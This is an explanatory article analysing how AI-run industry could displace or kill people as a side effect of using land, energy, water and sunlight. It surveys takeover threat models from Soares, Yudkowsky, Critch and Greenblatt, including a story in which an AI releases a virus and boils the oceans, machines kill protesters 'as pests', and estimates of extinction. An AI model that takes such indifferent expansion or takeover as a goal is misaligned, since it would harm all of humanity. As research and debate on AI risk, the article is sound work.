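# Human displacement as a side effect of AI industrial expansion and resource use

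## What it means for industry to displace people without hostility

Human displacement as a side effect of AI industrial expansion is a proposed way that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people without any person or machine wishing them harm. The computers that run AI need electricity and cooling, and the mines, factories and power plants that supply them need land, water and raw materials. People need most of the same things. If AI-run industry grew large enough, it could take so much that people in some places, or everywhere, could no longer survive.

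The idea covers industry at many scales, from today's data centers, which house the servers that train and run AI models, to automated industry spread across the solar system. That industry would include mines, factories, power plants and robots that can run and build more of themselves without human labor. Displacement could happen even in a multipolar world, where there are many powerful AI systems or AI-run organizations, none dominates the rest, and all are at peace.

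This kind of displacement is usually compared to how humans have displaced wildlife. Dave Rollo, who works for an advocacy group that opposes unlimited economic growth, argues in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that human demand for materials and energy has driven many species to the brink of extinction, and that a superintelligent AI's demands could marginalize people in the same way.

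### A forest and a farm

Suppose a family clears a forest to plant maize. They have nothing against the owls, deer and beetles that live there, most of which they have never seen. They just need the land. The owls lose the hollow trunks they nest in, and the deer lose their cover and winter food. Within a few years most of the animals are gone, though nobody has hunted them. Some starve, some crowd into the next wood and starve there, and others fail to breed. Goodwill toward the animals would have helped only if it had been strong enough to make the family plant less maize.

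Displacement as a side effect means that people lose the conditions they need to live because others use the same resources, with no intent to harm them. The loss has to affect food, water, breathable air, a bearable temperature or a place to live, so a fall in income or comfort is not enough by itself. It also has to come from the use of resources, and a rough test is whether the harm would disappear if there were plenty for everyone.

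An attack differs from displacement without hostility because an attacker wants the victims dead or beaten however much land there is. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined futures in which almost everyone dies, first by whether the killing was intended and then, if it was, by who intended it: states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In one of the intentional futures, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens. In the unintentional future, no one decides to kill. Region by region, covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some places. Most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

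In Critch and Tsimerman's story, job loss and political exclusion come before displacement. Robots take almost all the paid work, and people then become a small minority of consumers and a minority of voters. Neither loss is itself displacement, since someone without a job can live well on a pension, and plenty of people in history have eaten without having a vote. Conversely, the wells can run dry in a town where people have jobs and votes. But wages buy food, and votes shape the laws on land and water, so people who have lost both have little means of defending a farm, which is why the protests in the story fail.

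Displacement can become hard to distinguish from attack once the displaced resist. In the same story, some of the protesters turn violent, and the machines kill them "as pests". Similarly, a farming family with no ill will toward deer may still shoot the ones that eat its maize.

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them, contains a second borderline case. Soares points out that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. An AI that used living things as fuel would not be hostile to them, but their deaths would not be a side effect either, because they would be the resource.

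### Why peace among the powerful may not help

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who have no part in the decision and receive no payment for it. For example, a smelter might earn its owner $10 million a year while its smoke does $4 million of damage to the equipment of a large company next door and $30 million of damage to the crops and health of villagers downwind. The company next door can sue, stop trading or retaliate, so the owner pays it $4 million and keeps $6 million. Both companies are content and have no reason to fight. Because the villagers' losses appear in neither company's accounts, the smelter can keep running even though it causes a net loss of $24 million a year when everyone is counted.

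A balance of power among AI systems could work like that bargain. Each system would restrain itself because the others could hurt or reward it. This would keep the systems from harming each other, but it would give them no reason to spare a third party that can't hurt or reward them. Peace might even speed up the harm to that third party, since systems that spend less on weapons have more to spend on industry.

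Machines also differ from human neighbors in what they can tolerate. A human factory owner breathes some of the same air as the villagers, and so do the owner's children and customers. If the smoke didn't damage the machines next door, even the $4 million claim would disappear, and no powerful party would have a stake in cleaner air.

People might still be protected under a peaceful balance among the powers. The villagers are safer if they own shares in the smelter, buy its metal or elect the government that licenses it, or if one of the powers cares what happens to them. The argument is only that protection has to come from some tie of this kind, because peace among the powers does not provide it.

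Property rights do not rule out displacement either, because a long series of lawful sales, each at a fair market price, could leave people without the means to live. A solar company may offer a farmer more for a field than growing wheat there would ever earn, and the farmer may be glad to sell. If enough farmers sell, bread becomes more expensive and the poorest buyers go without. Economists usually treat a price effect like this separately from pollution, because the higher price that hurts buyers of bread benefits those who still sell it. But the sellers' gain does little to help people who can no longer afford to eat.

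### The channels of displacement

Industry could take the conditions of human life through seven channels:

- Solar fields, factories and server buildings can cover land that people farm or live on.
- Large buyers of energy can use up the supply that households depend on, or bid its price beyond what they can pay.
- Cooling systems and factories can draw down the rivers and aquifers that supply towns and crops.
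- Pollution can poison air, soil and water at levels that machines tolerate and people do not.
- Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends as waste heat, which Earth can shed only by radiating it to space, so a large enough industry would warm the planet whatever its fuel.
- Mining can strip inhabited ground and leave behind waste that contaminates the water around it.
- Construction in space could block sunlight on its way to Earth, above all a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its light.

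Researchers can already study whether AI's demand for energy raises prices, and the evidence so far is mixed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, describes effects in both directions in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Where supply is tight, new demand can force new investment and raise prices. Where there is spare capacity, a large and steady customer spreads the cost of existing plants and wires over more sales, and prices can fall. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, compared changes in price with changes in demand from 2019 to 2024 across US states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and concluded that growth in demand does not necessarily raise the price per unit.

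Data centers are harder for the grid to serve than most customers because they add large loads quickly, while power plants and transmission lines take years to build. They are also built close to people. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States lie within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000.

### Units and the present scale

A watt measures how fast energy flows and equals one joule per second. An electric kettle draws about 2,000 watts. A terawatt is a trillion watts, and a petawatt is a thousand trillion. World energy statistics often use exajoules per year instead. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and one terawatt running for a year is about 31.6 exajoules.

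The world uses primary energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Primary energy is energy as it comes from fuels and other sources, before power plants and engines lose part of it as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a figure of 633 exajoules a year, which equals 20 terawatts, but its table does not fully support this, since the fuels listed add up to only 450 exajoules. Better-documented totals for 2025 are also close to 20 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts. The IEA's total, as reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), is 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 terawatts.

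Data centers account for a small part of this. The IEA puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 percent in a year. World electricity use that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so the data centers' share was about 1.7 percent. Another IEA page gives 1.5 percent for 2025. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated nearly 2 percent, as Storrow (2026) reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*.

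All these figures include servers that have nothing to do with AI, such as those that store photographs or stream films. Nachtrieb and Smith attribute the whole amount to AI, which overstates AI's consumption. But the part built for AI is growing faster, and its consumption rose by 50 percent in 2025. The IEA expects data centers of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of world electricity demand.

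The last column of the table gives each energy flow in watts per square meter, averaged over Earth's whole surface of about 510 trillion square meters. The figure for sunlight follows from the solar values that Nachtrieb and Smith use, and includes the 30 percent that Earth reflects back to space.

| Flow of energy | Average power (terawatts) | Watts per square meter of Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|
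| Data centers' electricity, 2025 | 0.055 | 0.0001 |
| All electricity, 2025 | 3.3 | 0.006 |
| All primary energy | 20 | 0.04 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 340 |

By these numbers, AI now uses a small share of the world's energy, so worry about displacement has to rest on either local effects or future growth.

Growth is easiest to follow through the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. For steady growth at a modest rate, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a good estimate. World energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 54 years. Data centers' 17 percent corresponds to a little over four. Ten doublings multiply anything by about a thousand:

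2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,024

Ten doublings would take the world's energy use from 20 terawatts to about 20 petawatts, and just over three more would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Thirteen doublings would take about 700 years at the 2025 growth rate for total energy, or around 60 at 15 percent a year, the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith consider for an economy dominated by AI. These estimates are not forecasts, because they assume that growth rates stay constant. Shortages can slow growth, and the IEA already finds that scarce memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections make the more aggressive near-term projections for data centers less likely.

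### Four views and what divides them

Soares and others believe that machine industry indifferent to people would make Earth unlivable by default, because nothing in its aims would make it stop in time.

Others think that such an industry would give up almost nothing by sparing humans. Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so even a slight regard for people could be enough for an AI to leave them their planet. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* recounts AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that such regard is plausible, since people are somewhat nice to animals.

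A third position is that laws, prices and shortages of parts can keep growth within limits people can live with. A fourth is that the harm has already begun in places where data centers and the plants that power them compete with residents for electricity, water and clean air.

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can inform. One is how fast automated industry could double, since that affects whether legislatures have decades or months to respond. Another is how much heat, pollution and loss of land people could survive. It also matters whether efficiency could improve faster than industry grows, and whether building in space would reduce the burden on Earth or block its sunlight. Competition matters most for the hope that sparing people would require little sacrifice. If rival AI powers must expand as fast as they can or fall behind, even a small delay for the sake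 of humans could make a power lose its position. A final question is whether any protections for wildlife and for people who live beside industry have held when breaking them would have been profitable.

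## The view that indifferent machine industry makes Earth unlivable by default

### Soares's argument from indifference

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to the many people who expect that a superintelligent AI with no interest in humanity would ignore us and mine asteroids. The essay assumes an AI that doesn't care about people and has goals that more energy and matter would help it reach. Most large goals are like this, including proving theorems and settling other galaxies.

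Soares thinks it doesn't matter that living things contain very little energy compared with the Sun's output, because an AI could harvest both. If a forest yields more energy than the AI spends on cutting and burning it, an AI that gives no weight to whoever lives there would gain by taking the forest and has no reason to spare it.

An AI would use nearby resources first to avoid delay, because the universe is expanding and every year more galaxies pass beyond the reach of any probe that has not yet set out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, similarly said in a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, that an AI could start colonizing space slightly earlier if it first used up the easily reached energy on Earth's surface.

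Soares recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight delivers to the same area, but says the calculation was done years ago. A rough check gives a similar ratio of about seven. Land plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, and each tonne of dry matter releases about 18 billion joules when burned. Averaged over Earth's 149 trillion square meters of land, that is about 110 million joules per square meter, compared with about 16 million from an average day's sunlight at ground level. The ratio is much higher in a rainforest and close to zero in a desert.

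How much this energy would help an AI depends on how large its industry already is. The world's land plants hold about 16,000 exajoules, enough to run today's world economy for about 26 years. An industry of 20 petawatts would use it up in nine days. Burning the biosphere would therefore help an AI mainly at the start of its growth. Later, people would be in more danger from heat and lost farmland, or from cold if the AI built around the Sun and blocked too much of Earth's sunlight.

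Soares also argues that being useful would not protect people for long, because a capable enough AI could build better workers and trading partners than humans. Humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and many of those that remain are kept because some people like them.

The essay also gives a reason, unrelated to resources, for a superintelligence to kill people deliberately. People who have built one superintelligence might build a second, so the first would be safer with them dead.

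### The end state in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how the process might end in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable releases a cancer-causing virus that kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and robots replace the dead workers. Sable then makes itself far more intelligent and builds molecular factories that may double in number as often as once an hour.

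Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but they also describe what would happen if it did not. Fusion reactors would multiply until the main limit on growth was getting rid of their heat. Sable would let the planet warm and would use the oceans as coolant, boiling them. Anyone who lived through that would die when solar collectors destroyed the crops or a Dyson swarm blocked the sunlight. Finally, Sable would turn the matter of Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and interstellar probes.

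In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement, the two call this ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, but accept that its particular technologies are speculative. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, judged that the book had become science fiction by this point. The review also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who calls the book's parables and stories "a poor substitute for arguments". The story illustrates what indifference could lead to but adds little evidence about how likely that is.

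Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, gave a less exotic version of this view that doesn't depend on the oceans boiling. He wrote that the byproducts of rapid industrialization could wreck Earth's climate, and he considered this more important and more intuitively plausible than a sphere around the Sun.

### Why machines can survive where people cannot

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories about a network of automated companies. The stories end with the loss of resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

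The human body works only within a narrow range of temperatures. People cool themselves by sweating, which fails when the air is too hot and humid. The limit is a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of about 35 °C. Above it, even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours. Many industrial electronics, by contrast, are rated to work in surroundings of up to 85 °C.

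People also need oxygen, which normally makes up 21 percent of the air, and they lose consciousness if its share falls much below 10 percent. Electric motors and computers need no oxygen, and machines rust and burn less when there is less of it. Carbon monoxide kills people by taking oxygen's place in the blood, so it does not harm robots.

Food is perhaps the largest difference. A person needs only about 100 watts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the book's supplement. That is less than many desktop computers draw, but a person has to get it by eating. A solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, while a wheat field stores less than 1 percent in grain. A company that wants power for machines will therefore get much more energy from a field by covering it with panels than by growing wheat.

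Salt, dust and sulfurous gases corrode circuits, and chips and solar panels work less efficiently in heat, so automated industry would have some reason to limit pollution and warming. But it could often protect itself without protecting anyone else. Chip factories, for example, need much cleaner air than people do, and they get it by filtering the air inside the building.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) turns this difference in needs into a general argument: "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." It argues that an AI would probably bring about one of those states if it could transform the planet, people could not stop it, and nobody had tried to make it safe for them. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because industry would start from the present Earth, which people can survive, and change only what its activities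 affect, so the result would not be a random pick from all possible states. *ARCHES* concedes that the level of risk from any particular system is hard to judge without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe.

### How a machine economy could starve people

Critch and Tsimerman describe how the same outcome could come about without a single dominant AI. In their scenario, humanoid robots become common in 2027, and many people come to see them as friends who are being treated as slaves. Some places give them legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons, with a promise to donate their earnings to charity. Politicians all but promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and some countries later let AI systems hold office themselves. Once robots are the main customers as well as the main workers, businesses have less and less reason to serve people.

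Some steps in the scenario require only ordinary buying and selling, while others require either a change in the law or people with too little political power to defend themselves.

| Step in Critch and Tsimerman's story | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Robots take nearly all paid work | Prices: employers choose the cheaper worker |
| Robots earn and spend on their own account | A change in the law that makes robots legal persons |
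| Solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farms | Prices, wherever the law lets owners put farmland to any use |
| People cannot afford food | Prices, if people have lost their incomes and no government feeds them |
| Pollution toxic to people rises | Political exclusion, wherever laws now limit the pollution |
| Protests fail | Political exclusion |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a wheat farmer can pay $500 a year to rent a hectare and a solar company can pay $2,500. Today the solar company needs only a few fields, because its customers can use only so much electricity. An industry that kept building more machines would keep needing more land, and wheat farmers would have to match the $2,500 rent. At five tonnes of wheat per hectare, they would need to charge $400 more per tonne, so someone who eats 200 kilograms of grain a year would pay an extra $80.

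If the machine economy bid the rent up to $250,000, the extra cost would be about $10,000 a year. People who owned shares in that economy could probably pay it, but most people alive today could not. So prices alone could starve people if their incomes fell far enough behind. A government could prevent this by taxing the machine economy to pay for food, or by reserving land for crops. The famine in the story therefore depends on people losing political power as well as their jobs.

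### Critch's estimate

Critch estimates the chance of this kind of outcome in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work that people can. Critch gives a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result, and an "additional 50%" chance that humanity survives that stage but gradually cedes control of Earth to AGI and then dies out.

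The two figures add up to an 85 percent chance of extinction, because Critch counts any extinction that follows from an early loss of control only in the 35 percent. Critch's numbers therefore imply that humanity has a 65 percent chance of getting through the first stage and, if it does, about a 77 percent chance of dying out later. Critch places most of the additional 50 percent between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

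The 50 percent estimate covers more than displacement. Critch lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes, separately or together, and does not divide the figure among them. Critch thinks that, most likely, automated industries would gradually become able to sustain a whole economy without people.

This forecast does not require AI to be disobedient. Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until machines replace them too. Critch bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thinks more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are comfortable with human extinction. Those conversations are some evidence that such people exist. But the post does not show how the attitudes of a small minority lead to a figure as high as 50 percent, so that figure is best read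 as Critch's personal judgment.

### What happens if a premise fails

Soares's argument is weaker if growth is slow. At the 2025 growth rate, governments would have many generations to respond to heat from industry. The ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends heavily on speed, since its factories can double within hours. Critch and Tsimerman's story could unfold over several decades and still end in famine. But a slower loss of farmland would give people more time to change the law while they still had votes.

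The speed at which industrial growth becomes dangerous depends on how quickly institutions can react. *ARCHES* imagines half of all people suddenly thinking a thousand times faster. If polluting industries sped up the most, they could destroy much of the environment before anyone dealt with the damage.

Indifference is the premise with the least support. Soares says in the comments that the essay covers only what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and leaves the case for expecting one to other writing. Yudkowsky agrees in *Transcript* that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, but thinks a little care is as hard to build in as complete care. He compares this to running Windows 11 only occasionally, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

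The comparison works if programmers have to put in every value deliberately. Christiano doubts that values form so neatly, and thinks a little concern for people could arise in many ways. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, but considers war between AI systems a more likely cause than complete indifference. Nina Panickssery, another critic Johnson quotes, objects to concluding that an AI will have "a completely alien goal with limitless dedication" just because its goals can't be specified exactly.

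Critch considers obedience not enough to protect people other than the AI's owner. A perfectly obedient AI could carry out the same expansion if its owner didn't mind people starving.

The argument also holds only if owners and regulators are absent or powerless. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, and no government could regulate an AI that had already defeated it. In a multipolar world, where no single AI dominates, something else would have to stop regulators from acting. In Critch's 2021 stories, the automated companies switch to digital currencies that are hard to audit, and their cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs, and in one version of the story, governments cannot shut them down without a civil war.

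None of these failures is certain. Solar panels spreading over a country's wheat fields are much harder to miss than a payment in an unfamiliar currency. One commenter on Critch's estimate points out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter expects the harder problem to be convincing them that extinction is coming and getting them to agree on policies that would prevent it.

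## The view that sparing humans costs industry almost nothing

Soares's argument assumes that an AI would gain something by taking what people need. Other researchers accept this but think the gain would be negligible, because an industry spread across the solar system would get nearly all its energy and materials from places where nobody lives.

### Earth's share of the Sun's light

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, it covers an imaginary sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometers, and Earth intercepts a disk of that light with a radius of 6,371 kilometers. If R is Earth's radius and D is its distance from the Sun, Earth's share is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

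πR² ÷ 4πD² = (R ÷ 2D)² = (6,371 ÷ 299,200,000)² ≈ 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

A Dyson swarm that let Earth's sunlight through and collected all the rest would lose about one watt in every 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, though it would also have to keep its own waste heat from warming the planet.

In comments on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano similarly guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many things that bring them no material benefit, including showing respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

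### The $77 argument

Yudkowsky replied to this line of thought in a 2024 post, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Suppose a stranger asks someone with a fortune of $170 billion for $77. The request is for the same fraction of the fortune as Earth's fraction of the sunlight:

$170,000,000,000 × 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

The stranger will not get $77 from a billionaire just by pointing out how little it is. The billionaire has other uses for the money, just as an AI whose goals always benefit from more energy would have other uses for every watt.

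The comparison shows that people are not safe merely because sparing them would take few resources. It doesn't show that an AI would refuse to spare them, because rich people give away far more than one part in two billion of their money, though they choose who gets it. The stranger is asking for a gift, while people on Earth would be asking to keep what they already have. Most billionaires who would refuse a stranger $77 would not demolish the stranger's house to gain $77. But both law and conscience restrain billionaires, and an AI that had taken over might be subject to neither.

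So the dispute depends on whether an AI would care about people at all. Christiano expects that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on what weaker creatures want, even though evolution didn't specifically select for such kindness. Christiano thinks an AI might also acquire a little concern for people, since developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for seeming kind.

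Soares doubts that a little concern for humans would take the right form. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived, or remake people into something it liked better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, expects an AI's kindness to change as it thinks harder, until it gives no special weight to the people who happen to be alive. Christiano answers that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. All three are reasoning from a single intelligent species, humans, who have driven many other species to extinction.

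### How the price changes over time

The fraction of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies only to an industry that can already use most of the Sun's light. At first nearly all industry would be on Earth, where keeping land for people could require industry to give up a much larger share of the resources available to it.

Earth's land receives about 185 watts of sunlight per square meter on average, counting nights and clouds. Solar panels that turn a fifth of it into electricity would produce about 5,500 terawatts if they covered all the land. Suppose, for illustration, that people need half the land for farms, towns, forests and rivers.

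| Stage of industry | Power available if it spares nobody (terawatts) | Share lost by leaving people half the land |
|---|---|---|
| Today's scale | 20 | None: panels on 0.4 percent of the land would be enough |
| Panels on all of Earth's land | 5,500 | 50 percent |
| The same, plus 100 times as much power in space | 555,500 | 0.5 percent |
| A swarm that captures 1 percent of the Sun's light | 3.8 trillion | 7 parts in ten billion |

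Sparing humans therefore holds industry back a little at the beginning, a lot in the middle and hardly at all at the end. People would be in most danger after industry had filled the land that nobody needs but before it could easily build in space. An AI that cared only slightly about people might accept the constraint in the last row but not the one in the second.

An AI that planned far ahead could treat the loss in the middle stage as a delay. If growth is steady, industry that starts with half as much land needs one extra doubling to catch up. With only a tenth of the land, it needs about 3.3 extra doublings, which take 3.3 years if industry doubles every year and a little over three months if it doubles every month. Faster growth shortens this delay, though it also gives people less time to react.

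Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI with goals its developers did not intend. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

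A rough calculation supports the second figure. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. For each year of delay, that distance shrinks by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space lost in a year is three times the share of distance lost:

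3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A year's delay would thus cost about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion.

### When a small delay is expensive

The delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. Investors often value a dollar next year about 5 percent less than a dollar now. An AI that discounted the future at that rate would count a month's delay as a loss of 0.4 percent of everything it hoped to get, which is about four million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with people.

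Rivalry can also increase what an AI loses by sparing humans. If two equal AI powers have industries that double every month, and one waits a month for the sake of people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third. The two together lose almost nothing in the long run, but the one that waited loses a third of what it would have had. This is one reason Christiano fears war between AI systems more than complete indifference. Greenblatt thinks the powers could avoid the problem by agreeing to wait together, if they can coordinate.

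A third possibility is that an AI would want people to survive but never get around to arranging it. People and organizations rarely pursue their smallest priorities well, even those that need few resources, because each takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks this kind of neglect by an AI is plausible but unlikely.

Critics also question whether the loss should be measured as a fraction, such as a billionth, rather than in galaxies. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a year's delay gives up three or four of them. An AI that preferred a living Earth to an empty one might still prefer a whole galaxy to a living Earth. Greenblatt replies that the argument concerns an AI that would give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that is. He adds that even people who try to maximize the good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The small size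 of the loss therefore protects people only if the AI has this sort of concern, because an AI that cared only about the total amount of something it could make would take the galaxies.

### What a slight concern would buy

Keeping people alive takes fewer resources than keeping Earth livable. An AI could build shelters, move people into them and then let industry boil the oceans. It could also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which Greenblatt estimates might take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt expects preserving Earth to take less than a billionth, but an AI with very little regard for people might still choose the option that uses less. People in shelters would have lost their homes, farms and rivers, and would depend on the AI for air.

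Greenblatt gives rough probabilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken effectively all power. Greenblatt estimates perhaps an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70 percent. After allowing for stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Violence during the takeover and other causes raise the expected deaths to about half of all people.

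These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". They also rely heavily on trade with outsiders, such as aliens who might one day compensate the AI for keeping humans alive. A commenter on the notes for Redwood Research found the reasoning sensible but gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the hopeful scenarios to drinking poison and counting on a doctor to invent a cure.

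*John Clark Levin's Shortform* raises a different objection, that people would fight back and so are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If that is right, sparing people also takes resources to guard against them. Christiano thinks an advanced civilization could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources, but a weaker AI early in its expansion might find killing people easier.

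### Whether people could earn their keep

People might not need an AI's kindness if their work were worth more to it than their land. Some economists base this argument on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. In David Ricardo's example, a unit of cloth takes 100 hours of work in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 hours in England and 80 in Portugal. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, England saves 20 hours and Portugal saves 10 compared with each making both goods itself.

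*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a response to Yudkowsky's post on sunlight, points out that the example of England trading with Portugal assumes each country can refuse to trade and carry on alone. If England had conquered Portugal, it would still have assigned each worker to the most productive job, but it could have kept all the wine. Trade helps people only while the stronger party respects their ownership of themselves and their property.

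*On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that even free trade does not guarantee a wage people can live on. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would produce about 72,000 watts around the clock, enough to run 36 electric kettles. In a market where machine industry could use all available power, a person's work would have to be worth more than what machines could do with that power. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the $77, arguing that it would be odd if people could do more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could.

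Thompson (2025) is more hopeful, using a simple economic model to argue that even a greedy superintelligence would often limit what it took. If several superintelligences ruled different territories, people could flee from a harsh one to a milder one. A single ruler would want people to stay productive, much as a dictator who expects to collect taxes for decades avoids ruining the country. A superintelligence with only a short-term interest might still pay for goods, because people could withhold what they had not yet produced. But these incentives all depend on people producing something a superintelligence wants, and they weaken if it could get more from the land by removing the people.

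### Living on land and capital

The other main argument that industry could spare people while giving up little is based on property. People already own the land, the mines and the companies that are building AI. If the machine economy had to pay them rent and dividends, people without jobs could live on that income, and industry could grow without driving them out.

How well this would work depends partly on what happens to the price of land. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which machines can do all human work but the supply of land and other natural resources is fixed. Output is

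Y = A × F(K, L)^α × W^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, F combines machines (K) with human labor (L), and W is land. The exponent α is the share of income that machines and workers earn, and land earns the remaining 1 − α. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, so Trammell and Korinek use an α of 0.95.

In the long run, output in this model grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology. With an α of 0.95, a 1 percent annual improvement in technology would raise output by 20 percent a year. Workers' share of output would shrink toward zero. Their wages would stagnate even if technology improved human labor as much as machines, and would fall if it improved only machines that can fully replace people. But land would keep its 5 percent share of output, so rents would also rise by 20 percent a year. Farmland rents would double about every four years, while wages would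 stay flat at best.

People with shares could still lose out if they spent too much of what they earned. For example, someone might own $1 million in shares that return 25 percent a year, while the rent on the land that grows their food starts at $100 a year and rises by 20 percent a year. If they spend the whole $250,000 return every year, their income stays flat and the rent overtakes it after about 43 years. If they instead reinvest 80 percent of the return each year, starting with $200,000, their income grows as fast as the rent and they can pay it indefinitely. AIs that owned shares wouldn't need to buy food, so they could reinvest nearly everything, and people would have to save almost as much to keep their share of the economy.

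Owning the land itself is safer, because rising rents then go to the owner, but a tax on land values could still force a farmer to sell. At the rent of $250,000 a year in the earlier wheat example, a hectare might sell for $5 million. A 1 percent property tax would then be $50,000 a year, while the hectare's wheat brings in around $1,250 at today's prices.

Land could also become more expensive than the model implies. Trammell and Korinek accept that if machines could not make up for a shortage of land, land would eventually earn almost all income and growth would stop. They consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future because the share of income going to natural resources is small and not rising. That is reasonable evidence about an economy that uses 20 terawatts, but weak evidence about one that has covered much of Earth's land with solar panels. Cheap construction in space would limit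 the rise in rents if it came soon enough.

Most people have little property to live on, since the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. Some could earn money from work that customers want a human to do. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. But most of that money would come from other people, so some people would still need an income from property or the state.

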